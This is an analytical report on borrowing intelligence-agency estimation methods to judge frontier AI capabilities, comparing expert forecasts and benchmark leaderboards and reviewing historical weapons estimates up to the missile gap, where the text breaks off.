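# Intelligence analysis methods for tracking frontier AI capabilities

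## What intelligence estimates are and why they are proposed for AI

An intelligence estimate is a written judgement made from incomplete evidence for someone who has to make a decision. Governments ask for one when they need to know, for example, how many missiles a rival has or how close a country is to having a nuclear weapon. In the United States the most formal kind is the National Intelligence Estimate (NIE), which gives the agreed judgement of the country's intelligence agencies. Ford, in *Estimative Intelligence*, calls the NIE the agencies' most authoritative analytic product. The first appeared in 1950. Clark, in *Notes on Estimating*, counted more than a thousand over the next seventeen years, and a joint board of the agencies had to approve each one.

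Over the decades, intelligence agencies developed methods for writing estimates, such as ways to grade doubtful sources and test competing explanations. Some writers on AI policy now want to apply these methods to frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, whether or not their developers have released them. Outsiders see only part of the evidence about such a model, as they once did with Soviet missiles. However, anyone with access to the model can run it, which was not true of the missiles.

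### Facts, estimates and forecasts

Sherman Kent, who chaired the CIA's Board of National Estimates in the 1950s and 1960s, explained estimates in *Words of Estimative Probability* with the example of an analyst's briefing on a foreign airfield. Some of the briefing is fact. Some of it concerns the airfield's character, which the analyst has to infer but people in that country know perfectly well. The rest concerns whether the country will lengthen the runways, which may be unknowable for now because its leaders may not have decided. Kent remarked that the most important passages of intelligence writing contain far more estimates than facts, because the other side often guards most closely what an analyst most wants to know.

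Later writers call the questions with hidden but knowable answers "puzzles" and those with undecided answers "mysteries." RAND's *Assessing the Tradecraft of Intelligence Analysis* (2008), by Gregory Treverton and Bryan Gabbard, gives the accuracy of Soviet missiles as an example of a puzzle and the time of al Qaeda's next attack as an example of a mystery. More information can solve a puzzle but can only help an analyst frame a mystery, because the outcome depends on choices people have not yet made, sometimes in response to what the analyst's own government does.

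A forecast is about the future, but an estimate can also be about something that is already true or false. Stebbins, Dictus and Gistaro (2026), in *Aligning Forecasting Methods to Support Intelligence Community Analytic Tradecraft*, treat forecasting as one part of intelligence analysts' work, alongside forming judgements and generating insights, and as a support for older techniques rather than a replacement. The distinction between estimates and forecasts largely applies to AI too. Whether a model on a developer's servers can carry out a certain cyberattack is a secret, but no amount of access would settle what that developer's models will be able to do in two years.

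Analysts also distinguish capability from intention. The U.S. Intelligence Community, the collective name for the American agencies, lists capabilities, plans and intentions as separate subjects of its reporting, and it leaves policy recommendations to others. Capability is usually easier to assess than intention because it concerns things more than people, but there are exceptions. RAND points out that Soviet weapons programmes ran more or less independently of U.S. actions, while terrorists adapt their methods to whatever gaps they find, so even their capabilities are partly a mystery.

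AI models fall somewhere between the two. A trained model is a fixed object, but its performance depends on elicitation, the effort and tools that testers or users apply to get its best work, and people may soon find better tools. Intention includes both the developer's plans for the model and the model's own tendencies to use its capabilities, which AI researchers call propensities and try to measure separately.

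### Technical intelligence and the rules of analysis

Technical intelligence covers the weapons, science and technology of others, and is the branch of intelligence closest to judging AI models. Analytic tradecraft is the set of rules and methods analysts use to reach and state a judgement. Much of it was once custom, but in 2004, after the attacks of September 2001 and the mistaken prewar judgements about Iraqi weapons, Congress passed a law requiring common standards. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which oversees the agencies, set them out in Intelligence Community Directive 203 in 2007. The current text is ODNI's *Analytic Standards* (2015), with technical amendments since, and the director approved the standards again in June 2023.

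ODNI requires analysis to be objective, independent of political considerations, timely and informed by all available sources. Its fifth standard is that analysis must follow nine tradecraft standards, which tell analysts to:

1. describe the quality and credibility of their sources, including a source's access, motives and possible bias, and the chance of deception;
2. express uncertainty and explain where it comes from, using a fixed scale of probability words;
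3. distinguish the underlying information from their own assumptions and judgements;
4. assess plausible alternative explanations;
5. address what the customer needs to know and what follows from it;
6. argue clearly, with the main message first;
7. explain how a judgement differs from earlier ones, or why it has stayed the same;
8. make the most accurate judgements they can, without dodging hard ones for fear of being wrong;
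9. use charts and other visual material where it helps.

Under the third item, analysts have to state an assumption openly when their argument depends on it, explain how the judgement would change if the assumption proved false, and, where they can, name the signs that would change their minds. ODNI defines an assumption as a supposition that frames or supports an argument, and a judgement as a conclusion based on information, analysis and assumptions. Suppose a company publishes a model's score on a programming test. The score is information, the claim that the test resembles ordinary programming work is an assumption, and the claim that the model can do ordinary programming work is a judgement.

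The second item separates likelihood, which is how probable an event is, from confidence, which is how good the evidence and reasoning are. An analyst can judge an event very likely on weak evidence, and readers should know both.

ODNI reviews hundreds of finished products for compliance and reports the results to Congress every year. But most of the nine standards govern how analysts reason and write. An estimate could satisfy eight of them and still be wrong, so a good compliance record is weak evidence that the methods produce accurate answers.

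### Who measures frontier models, and what they find

The corresponding terms in AI are newer. An evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do in some domain. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks used to score models, and a leaderboard ranks models by those scores. *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), published by the Frontier Model Forum, an association of leading developers, describes how its members use these tools. Automated benchmarks run quickly but often give an incomplete picture. Experts' attempts to provoke dangerous behaviour, and studies that compare people working with and without the model, take longer but provide stronger evidence about the real world.

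Developers test their own models, and several have published frameworks that tie the results to safety measures. Outside the companies, the main trackers are METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, and Epoch AI, a research group. The UK AI Security Institute and the US Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, both government bodies, also test models. The trackers share some tools, and METR (2026) describes Inspect, the UK institute's open-source software for running evaluations, as widely adopted.

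METR's best-known measure is the time horizon, which it introduced in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025). According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR pays skilled people to do a large set of tasks, mostly in software, and records how long they take. It then gives the model six independent attempts at each task and fits a curve relating the model's chance of success to the time people took. The task length at which the curve crosses 50% is the model's 50% time horizon. This measures how hard a task the model can manage, not how long the model works. It is also an average over uneven results. GPT-5 had a horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes, but of the tasks of roughly that length, it succeeded every time on a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

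That was in 2025, and by November 2026 leading models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra could finish tasks that take a person about a working week, according to *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026). The length of the tasks they could finish was doubling every 3.6 months. These figures come from METR's latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), which also warns that measuring those capabilities is getting harder.

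Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into one scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* that GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 shared the top score of 169 in late October, three points ahead of Google's Gemini 4 Argon.

AI models perform much worse on tasks where success is hard to check. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of the results useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Epoch gave six models eleven tasks from its own work. Mantell and Stewart write that the best models did well at coding and data analysis, but that none reliably met Epoch's standards, and that the models fell short at designing informative experiments and interpreting results.

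These results are mostly for public models, but the leading companies have stronger ones in-house, as Mowshowitz (2026) stresses in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI is recursive self-improvement, AI that builds better AI). Mowshowitz notes that, based on public models alone, one can argue that the pace of progress has barely changed apart from a single jump. When Anthropic's internal models are included, progress is nearly twice as fast as it was before.

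### The case for borrowing the methods

Intelligence estimates are proposed for AI because the evidence is incomplete, and the best illustration is a study that had unusually good access. In the autumn of 2026, Anthropic let METR examine how much AI was speeding up the company's own research. METR saw internal training metrics and benchmark scores for unreleased models, and interviewed staff. It concluded that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as they had from March 2024 to October 2025, with a range of roughly 1.3 to 3 times. But Anthropic had the right to redact, and METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that the company removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it did so because the material could help other developers move faster.

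Like a minister reading an intelligence estimate, a reader of the published assessment therefore sees the conclusion but not most of the best evidence. The company that controls the evidence also has a commercial interest in how the matter looks. Intelligence rules about describing sources and stating confidence exist for readers in this position. People with access to the redacted evidence still had to use judgement. METR reports that much of it had several plausible interpretations, and that both its own researchers and Anthropic's were very uncertain how to put it together. Intelligence analysts have procedures for evidence that fits more than one explanation.

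Timing is another reason to use estimates for AI, since they are meant for decisions that cannot wait for proof. *The Singapore Consensus* (2025), a statement of research priorities that grew out of a meeting of more than 100 AI scientists and officials from 11 countries, discusses what the International AI Safety Report calls the evidence dilemma. People who act early on an emerging risk may spend effort on measures that prove useless or unnecessary, but if they wait for clear evidence, it may be too late to act.

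*The Singapore Consensus* also recommends structured analytical techniques for risks that have not yet materialised, and observes that they are "not yet widely used in AI risk assessment". This supports the general claim that AI risk assessment lacks written, step-by-step methods for reasoning under uncertainty. It gives less support for adopting the methods of intelligence agencies, which the document does not discuss. The techniques it lists include scenario planning, probabilistic risk assessment and the Delphi method of pooling expert opinion, and its precedents for them come from nuclear safety and aviation. Whether the intelligence versions are the right ones to adopt depends on how they have performed in tests.

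### The main doubt

American analysts could not test-fire Soviet missiles, so they inferred their range from photographs, intercepted signals and the occasional defector. An AI model, however, can be copied, run many times and given any task the tester chooses. Testing a model directly is the obvious way to find out what it can do, so elaborate methods for weighing indirect evidence seem unnecessary.

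This objection seems correct for a released model and a short task with a checkable answer, because a good test is better evidence than a careful argument about what the test would show. The objection is weaker the more a case differs from this one, most obviously when the model is unreleased and outsiders can test it only if the developer agrees.

Tests also become less reliable at the top of their range. In May 2026 METR warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with the tasks it then had. The November update includes much longer tasks, but the human times for these are estimates, so measurements of the most capable models now depend partly on judgement.

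A failed test is weaker evidence than a passed one. A model that completes a task without cheating has the ability to do it, but a model that fails may still have the ability if the testers didn't draw it out. Officials often want to rule out a given harmful capability, but *The Singapore Consensus* states that current tests are not sufficient to do so.

Finally, analysts have to relate test results to real-world use. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared task lengths extrapolated from benchmark scores with data from OpenAI and Google on their own staff's use of AI. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated task lengths were 33 times OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times Google's. The benchmarks and the company data cover different kinds of work, so the gap does not prove the benchmarks wrong about what they measure. But a gap this large means that someone has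 to judge which figure is relevant to the decision at hand, and rerunning the benchmark cannot settle that.

Direct testing therefore leaves analysts less to estimate, but it does not remove the need for estimates. It gives AI analysts a source of evidence that missile analysts lacked, and they should use it wherever they have access.

### An invented example

Suppose a developer announces that its unreleased model completes month-long software projects without human help. An official who must decide whether to act on the announcement asks an analyst whether it is true, and the analyst initially has no other evidence. A working month is about 160 hours, four times the working week that Faisal reports for the leading models. If that length doubled every 3.6 months, it would reach 160 hours in a little over seven months, so the claim is ambitious but not absurd for an unreleased model. The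 wording is also ambiguous. "Completes" could mean half the time or nearly always, the developer may have picked the projects, and "without human help" may not count the people who wrote the specifications. The developer knows the answers, so the analyst's question is a secret rather than a mystery.

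## How well expert judgement and benchmark leaderboards track AI capabilities

An official who wants to know what AI models can do can ask people who work in the field or look up the models' benchmark scores. Intelligence methods take more time and staff, so they are worth adopting only if they give better answers. Researchers have studied how well both experts and benchmarks perform. Most of the evidence on experts concerns forecasts, because these can be checked once the forecast date arrives, while hardly anyone checks experts' opinions about what models can do today.

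### Surveys of AI researchers

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* reports the largest survey of AI researchers. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues ran it in October 2023 and published it in a journal two years later. They surveyed people who had recently published at six leading venues, and 2,778 responded. They mainly asked when unaided machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Each respondent gave three pairs of a year and a probability. The researchers fitted a curve to each person's answers and averaged the curves.

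The combined curve reached 50% in 2047. In the previous survey, in the summer of 2022, it had reached 50% in 2060, so the date moved 13 years closer in little more than a year. In the six years before that, it had moved by only one year. ChatGPT came out between the last two surveys and seems to have changed many minds. The latest survey also added four venues to the original two, but researchers from the new venues held similar opinions to the rest.

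The wording of the question affected the forecasts more than the year's news did. The half of respondents who were given fixed probabilities and asked for years implied a wait of 17 years for a 50% chance, while the half who were given fixed years and asked for probabilities implied 34 years. When Grace and colleagues asked about every occupation instead of every task, the 50% date was 2116. An occupation is roughly a set of tasks, so the two questions should have similar answers, and Grace and colleagues do not know why the dates are almost 70 years apart.

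A newer source is the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a monthly Forecasting Research Institute survey of over 330 computer scientists, economists and other specialists. In the spring of 2026, the institute asked about artificial general intelligence, which it defined as a commercial system that outperforms a very good professional at nearly all non-physical work, at no more than five times the cost. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports that the median expert put an 80% chance on most of the panel agreeing before 2100 that such a system exists, and expected this to happen in 2050 if it happened at all. That is three years later than the 2023 survey's date, even though this definition leaves out physical work, but the two surveys' questions differ too much to show whether opinion has changed.

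Published survey results can also misstate what the experts said. *Introducing LEAP*, the panel's launch announcement, reported that the average expert saw a 23% chance of "rapid" AI progress by 2030. The institute had actually asked what share of the panel would pick that description in 2030, and it later corrected the report.

### Forecasts of named milestones

Narrower questions are easier to check. The 2023 survey asked when each of 39 specific tasks would become feasible, meaning that one of the best-resourced labs could build a system to do it within a year if it chose to. Respondents' expected waits were among the longest for two mathematical tasks (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024, preprint). They gave an even chance that AI could prove theorems publishable in top mathematics journals within 22 years, and that it could solve a long-standing open problem, such as one of the Millennium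 Prize problems, within 27 years.

Experts had given AI a 50% chance of solving a Millennium Prize problem by 2050, but it took three years. OpenAI released a solution to one, the Navier–Stokes problem, in September 2026. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) describes how Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, proved another, the Riemann hypothesis, that November while working with the company's Claude model. The forecast left some probability for earlier years, and the second proof may not strictly count as a machine's because Alpöge took part. But the experts had expected this one to take the longest of all 39 tasks.

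The most thoroughly scored record of forecasts comes from a 2022 tournament in which the Forecasting Research Institute collected predictions from 169 people. Some were experts in the questions' subjects, and others were "superforecasters", a name that the psychologist Philip Tetlock and collaborators first gave to the most accurate two percent of participants in a tournament run by IARPA, the research arm of the U.S. intelligence agencies. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* compares the predictions with the outcomes of the first 38 questions. Four of these concerned AI results: a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad and high scores on three benchmarks. The table gives the probability that each group had assigned to what happened.

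| Outcome | Superforecasters | AI experts |
|---|---|---|
| Gold-medal performance at the Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |

Both groups expected slower progress than occurred, and the superforecasters were further off. All four errors follow from the same rapid improvement in language models, so they are not independent. Forecasters do not always underestimate technology, as the same people overestimated how cheap green hydrogen would become and how much carbon dioxide machines would remove from the air.

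Across all 38 questions, experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate. Neither group's individual members did better than two simple rules, predicting no change and extending the current trend. The institute explains that many questions favoured these rules because they concerned unlikely events that did not happen or quantities that changed slowly. The median of everyone's forecasts was much more accurate than a typical individual's, but no better than extending the trend. Most of the questions were not about AI, so this is only indirect evidence about AI forecasting. It does suggest that a new method should have to beat both the experts and trend extrapolation.

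LEAP's forecasts have so far also underestimated progress. The median expert predicted a top score of 14% in 2026 on LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard), a set of difficult programming problems, and 33% by the end of 2030. *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% on one quarterly set of problems soon after the survey closed, although later sets may be harder. In the spring of 2026, experts predicted that the best model would have a METR time horizon of 3.4 hours at an 80% success rate by the end of the year. METR published a result of 3.1 hours while the survey was still open.

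Forecasters who follow AI closely have predicted benchmark scores much better than real-world effects. At the end of 2024, the online project AI Digest asked 421 people, many of them junior AI professionals who expected fast progress, to predict the state of AI a year later. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* reports the results. The median forecast for FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, was 40%, and the best score was 40.7%. Forecasts for three of the other four benchmarks were fairly close, and the forecast for the fourth, the cybersecurity benchmark Cybench, was 20 points too low. On real-world effects, the same people expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to reach a combined annualised revenue of $16 billion, about half the actual $30.4 billion, and they expected three times as much public concern about technology as pollsters found.

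Leaders of AI companies may have the best forecasting record, at least for recent years. *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) compared several groups' forecasts with 18 months of progress. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most, and AI experts underestimated it less. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic, as what they expected in six months took between six and 18 months. They have a commercial reason to overstate progress, but they also see unreleased models, and that access seems to have mattered more over this period.

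A question's resolution rules can also make a forecast's score a poor measure of how well it predicted AI capabilities. In an early round of LEAP, experts gave a median probability of about 20% to AI solving, or substantially helping to solve, a Millennium Prize problem by 2030. The question required the Clay Mathematics Institute, which awards the prizes, to have accepted the solution, and Clay waits at least two years after publication. In Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*, Dan Mayland explains that he noticed this rule and put the chance for 2027 at 2%. Clay cannot accept proofs published in 2026 before 2028, so his forecast will score very well even though AI was helping to solve these problems well before the deadline.

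The size of these errors has varied too much to correct by moving every expert forecast earlier by a fixed amount, and forecasts about public concern erred in the opposite direction. An analyst can reasonably conclude from the record that expert doubt about a near-term AI capability is weak evidence against it.

### How benchmark scores go wrong

Benchmark scores record what a model did rather than what someone thinks it will do, so they seem to avoid these problems. But a score is evidence of an ability only if the test measures that ability, and tests can fail to do so in several well-documented ways.

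One problem with benchmarks is contamination, which occurs when a model is trained on tasks later used to test it. SWE-bench Verified, a widely used test of AI programming, consists of 500 real problems from public Python projects. A model gets credit for a problem if its change to the code passes the project's tests. The original programmers' solutions are also public, and AI developers train models on large amounts of public code. In February 2026 OpenAI declared that the benchmark had lost its value, according to Epoch AI's page *SWE-bench Verified* (September 2026). Models had been trained on some of the problems, and many of the tests that OpenAI audited rejected correct solutions.

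The two faults make each other worse. If a test accepts only the original programmer's fix, a model that remembers that fix will pass, while a model that works out another equally good one will fail. The faults also went unnoticed for some time. In its review of the 2025 forecasts, Epoch AI wondered why scores had stopped near 81% when forecasters expected 88%. It doubted that faulty problems were the reason, because earlier checks had put the error rate at 5 to 10%.

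One remedy is to ask questions whose answers do not exist yet. ForecastBench, which the Forecasting Research Institute runs, has models assign probabilities to future events. Epoch AI points out that training data therefore cannot contain the answers. This method works for testing forecasting but is harder to apply to programming.

Saturation occurs when models score so close to the maximum that a benchmark can no longer separate them. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, RAND, 2026), which language models drafted and human researchers checked, reports that leading benchmarks often saturate within two years of release. The best score on Cybench, a hacking benchmark, rose from 35% to 82% during 2025, leaving only 18 points for later gains. A reader who saw only the scores might then conclude that progress in hacking had slowed, even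 if it had not. Near the maximum, errors in the test can also affect scores more than differences between the models do.

Selective submission affects leaderboards that rely on developers to enter their models. On Chatbot Arena, users put a question to two unnamed models and vote for the better answer, and the site turns the votes into ratings. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan et al., 2025) found that the site had let a few companies test many versions of a model privately and publish only the results they liked. Meta tested 27 versions before it released Llama 4. If all 27 had been equally good and their ratings had differed only by chance, the highest rating would have been, on average, about two standard errors above the true value. Meta's versions were not identical, so some of the best one's advantage was probably real, but the published rating does not show how much. The study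 also estimated that Google and OpenAI had each received about a fifth of the site's data, which they could use to adapt their models to its users' tastes.

Leaderboards can miss the best model as well as overrate a weaker one. Google's Gemini 3 Pro had the top score at the end of 2025 on RE-Bench, METR's set of machine learning research problems, but according to Epoch AI, Claude Opus 4.5 or GPT-5.2 might have beaten it if anyone had tested them.

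Finally, two testers can get different scores from what appears to be the same model because they use different methods to elicit its capabilities. When OpenAI announced o3 in December 2024, it reported a score of about 25% on FrontierMath, where no earlier model had exceeded 2%. Epoch AI tested the public version in April 2025 and got about 10%. Epoch suggested that OpenAI might have used better supporting software, let the model compute for longer, or run a different selection of problems. OpenAI had also released a different version from the one it tested in December. Both figures could be correct, since the company may be able to get more out of its model than a customer would. An analyst worried about what a well-funded group could do would want OpenAI's figure, while Epoch's is more useful to someone deciding whether to buy the product.

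### When the choice of measure decides the answer

Even sound measures of capability can disagree. For *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (November 2026), Epoch AI tested models on tasks from its own work and had its staff grade the results by hand. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra were roughly tied on Epoch's Capabilities Index. But when staff graded them against the standard Epoch expects of its employees, GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% and Fable 5.2 scored 17 points higher.

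The 17-point gap is large for two models that tied on the index, but the test had only eleven tasks, all from a single employer. The gap amounts to less than two tasks' worth of marks, so a different selection of tasks might have produced a smaller gap or none. The result is good evidence that models that tie on an index can differ at a particular job, and weaker evidence that Fable 5.2 is better at work in general.

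The same problem affects estimates of how far open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, are behind the best closed ones. Governments care about this gap because developers cannot withdraw a model once people have copied it. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026), Sebastian Raschka used general benchmark scores to estimate that the best open-weight model, the Chinese Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind. Epoch AI's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, published in October, found a larger gap in cybersecurity. Part of the difference may be due to timing, since Kimi's weights became public in early November, after Epoch's estimate. The rest is probably because the two measured different capabilities. The gap also depends on which country's models are compared, since Raschka found that the best American open-weight model was about six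 months behind.

An official who asks how long the country has before a dangerous capability becomes freely available could therefore hear three months or seven. For an official worried about hacking, Epoch's figure is more relevant but older. Someone has to decide which figure to use and explain why, because the scores alone don't show which one fits the official's question.

### DeepSeek's R1 and the specialists

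In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, an open-weight model that reasons at length before it answers and came close to OpenAI's best public model at mathematics and programming. *Anticipating and Navigating Strategic Technological Surprise* (Langan Riekhof and Lin, 2026) describes it as a strategic shock for American policymakers, who had assumed that China could not build globally competitive advanced AI. The paper compares it to Sputnik, the 1957 satellite, which surprised Americans more because the Soviet Union had built it than because a satellite was possible.

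People who followed Chinese AI companies had already seen strong signs. DeepSeek had put a preview of its reasoning model online in November 2024. In late December it released V3, the base model for R1, with a technical report that gave benchmark scores close to those of leading American models and a cost of under $6 million for the final training run. Specialists discussed both the preview and the report at the time.

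The benchmarks and the specialists had therefore both done reasonably well, but policymakers were still surprised. Langan Riekhof and Lin list reasons why decision makers can be surprised even after a warning: the warning may come too early, the event may seem improbable, or leaders may be busy with more immediate threats or ignore experts whose message does not suit them. It is hard to say which of these applied to R1, but none of them is a fault in measurement, so a better benchmark would have done little to help. A written estimate addressed to a particular official might have helped if its authors had questioned the assumption about China.

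### What each does well

Benchmarks have advantages over expert judgement. Anyone with access can rerun one, often within hours and at little cost, and can compare this year's models with last year's on the same tasks. Benchmarks have been most useful for showing trends, as the 2022 tournament's simple rule suggests. The people who forecast FrontierMath accurately also had benchmark data to work from, which they lacked for revenue and public opinion.

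People still have to interpret trends. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) forecasts when a leading AI company would rather lay off its human software engineers than stop using AI to code. The three forecasters used to base this forecast on METR's time horizon, but they now say that method has huge weaknesses. It is unclear which time horizon, if any, would correspond to such a system, and people disagree strongly about whether the trend will steepen. Lifland and his colleagues have since added two other kinds of evidence, AI companies' revenue and estimates of how much AI speeds up those companies' programmers.

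Experts are most useful when they examine work closely. Epoch's graders noticed that models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts, had trouble picking out the important findings and preferred their own output to better work by humans. A test that marks only final answers would miss most of this. Experts can also see how a test differs from the job it is meant to represent. For example, the problems in RE-Bench give the model quick, clear feedback, as Epoch AI notes, while real AI research involves very large codebases and many tasks at once. A high score therefore does not mean a model can replace a researcher. The evidence for this kind of expert judgement is better than for the dates experts forecast, though nobody has scored it as carefully.

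These two sources lead to very different conclusions about the developer's unreleased model in the invented example. In the spring of 2026, LEAP's median expert thought that models would not reach an 80% success rate on eight-hour tasks until about 2030, which would make the developer's claim about month-long projects look years premature. On METR's trend, models are only about seven months away from a 50% success rate on month-long tasks. Because the experts' forecasts have been too slow, the analyst should give more weight to the trend and treat the claim as early by months, not years. Todd's comparison also supports this, although it covers company leaders' forecasts and not their claims about models they already have. No public leaderboard includes the model, so the developer's claim is still the analyst's only evidence about the model itself.

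## What past estimates of weapons and technologies got wrong and right

Rivals' technology has often surprised policymakers, as DeepSeek's R1 did in 2025. Governments declassify estimates after some decades and sometimes order inquiries into the worst ones, so historians can compare what analysts wrote with what was true. Five American cases are especially well known: the Soviet atomic bomb, the Sputnik satellite, the supposed missile gap, India's nuclear tests and Iraq's weapons programmes. The agencies' estimate was right in one of these cases and wrong in different ways in the other four.

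### The Soviet atomic bomb, 1949

After the Second World War, American analysts knew very little about the Soviet bomb project because the secret police ran its sites deep inside the country and Soviet physicists had stopped publishing on the subject. *How the CIA Missed Stalin's Bomb* (Steury, 2005) describes how the CIA's analysts, many of them veterans of the American bomb project, relied instead on what they thought they could measure, most importantly uranium ore. The United States and Britain had taken control of the main foreign sources, and prewar geological surveys showed no rich deposits in the Soviet Union.

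In July 1948, CIA director Roscoe Hillenkoetter sent the president the agency's *Estimate of the Status of the Russian Atomic Energy Project*. He wrote that it was "remotely possible" for the Soviet Union to complete its first bomb by mid-1950, but that the most probable date was mid-1953. The CIA repeated this projection on 24 August 1949, five days before the Soviet Union tested a bomb.

Accounts of the size of the error differ. According to Burr, in *Intelligence and the Detection of the First Soviet Nuclear Test, September 1949*, Hillenkoetter argued a few weeks after the test that the CIA had been wrong by only a "few months". Langan Riekhof and Lin put the error at five years or more, and cite the 1948 memorandum as their example. The test came about ten months before the earliest date in the memorandum and three years and ten months before the most probable one. Hillenkoetter's estimate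 of the error is therefore defensible only if measured from the earliest date, which he himself had called remotely possible.

More study did not improve the CIA's forecasts of a Soviet atomic bomb, which Steury says became more precise but less accurate. In October 1946 the CIA expected a bomb between 1950 and 1953. By December 1947 its analysts doubted that the Soviet Union could build one before 1953 and were almost certain that it could not before 1951.

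The analysts also had evidence that should have changed their minds. In December 1946 an engineer at a chemical works near Bitterfeld, in eastern Germany, reported that it was making very pure calcium for the Soviet Union. By January it was shipping 30 tons a month, while the entire United States made three to five tons a year. Calcium that pure, in those quantities, had no use except to extract uranium metal from ore, and the shipments were large enough to produce 60 tons of metal a month. In June 1947 the analysts worked out that the Soviet Union seemed to be building two large reactors, but they rejected this conclusion because their estimate of Soviet ore reserves was too low to support a project of that size. The Soviet Union was already mining usable ore in the Urals.

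The CIA failed at analysis. Its analysts used a weak figure from prewar surveys to dismiss a strong one from a well-placed source. They also based their timetable on the American project, without accounting for what Soviet scientists gained from spies, German specialists, published American reports and knowing that a bomb could work.

Estimates of a country's AI progress based mainly on how many advanced chips it can import have a similar weakness. The chip count may be accurate, but the supply limits progress only if the country's engineers need as many chips as the leading developers did.

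### Sputnik, 1957

The agencies did much better with the first satellite. In 1955 the Soviet Union announced that it would launch one during the International Geophysical Year, a scientific programme that ran from July 1957 to the end of 1958. *Sputnik and US Intelligence* (Ryan and Keeley, 2017) traces how the CIA interpreted this and later evidence. In December 1955 the agencies estimated that the Soviet Union could have a simple satellite in orbit by 1958. In March 1957 they judged that it could do so that year, and Sputnik was launched on 4 October.

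In July, CIA director Allen Dulles told the Defense Department that his analysts had too little evidence to give a probability for any launch date. A CIA report of 30 September even left the impression that a launch was not close.

President Eisenhower was not surprised, because officials had kept him informed for years and had warned him that the first country in orbit would gain prestige. He nevertheless chose a slower American satellite project, partly to keep it from interfering with work on military missiles. Outside the administration, only a few senior members of Congress had heard the estimates. Newspapers accused the CIA of failing, and Eisenhower did not reveal the warnings to correct them. The failure came after the estimate, when the president gave little weight to how the public would react and secrecy kept the warning from almost everyone else.

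Ryan and Keeley wrote for the journal of the CIA, which has some interest in clearing its name, but the estimates and their dates support their account. Luck also played a part. The CIA's reviewers observed in 1958 that analysts had said the Soviet Union could launch a satellite in 1957 but had never predicted that it would. Another internal review found that the March estimate rested more on educated guesses than on hard facts.

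### The missile gap, 1957 to 1961

Six weeks before Sputnik, the Soviet Union announced it had tested an intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM), which could carry a nuclear warhead to the United States. American analysts followed later tests by radar and intercepted signals. In February 1959, Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev said his country was mass-producing the missiles. Nobody in Washington knew how many it had deployed. American U-2 spy planes had photographed the test ranges, but not most of the areas where missiles might be.

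The February 1960 National Intelligence Estimate *Soviet Capabilities for Strategic Attack Through Mid-1964* described the Soviet effort as "not a crash program" but still projected 140 to 200 missiles on launchers by mid-1961. Six months later, the agencies could no longer agree on a range. *Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack Through Mid-1965* set out three possible Soviet programmes, and different agencies supported different ones. The CIA's *Briefing Notes re Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack* (1961) give the resulting estimates for mid-1961. Bird and Bird's *Penetrating the Iron Curtain* gives the true numbers, which analysts worked out later.

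| Who made the estimate, and when | Launchers in mid-1961 | Launchers in mid-1963 |
|---|---|---|
| Most agencies, February 1960 | 140–200 | 350–450 |
| CIA, August 1960 | 150 | 400 |
| Air Force, August 1960 | 200 | 700 |
| Army and Navy, August 1960 | 50 | 200 |
| Most agencies, September 1961 | 10–25 (in September) | 75–125 |
| Air Force, September 1961 | about 50 | about 250 |
| Actual number | 4 | 91 |

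In 1960, every agency greatly overestimated how many launchers the Soviet Union would have in mid-1961. Even the Army and Navy predicted twelve times the actual number.

The armed services had a stake in the estimates, because a large Soviet missile force would strengthen the Air Force's claim to a bigger share of the defence budget. Greg Thielmann, in the Arms Control Association's *The Missile Gap Myth and Its Progeny*, points out that high numbers benefited both the Air Force and the Democrats who campaigned on them in 1960, but that their motives are hard to establish. Self-interest cannot fully explain the high estimates, because the State Department's intelligence office also leaned towards them, though the department did not buy missiles.

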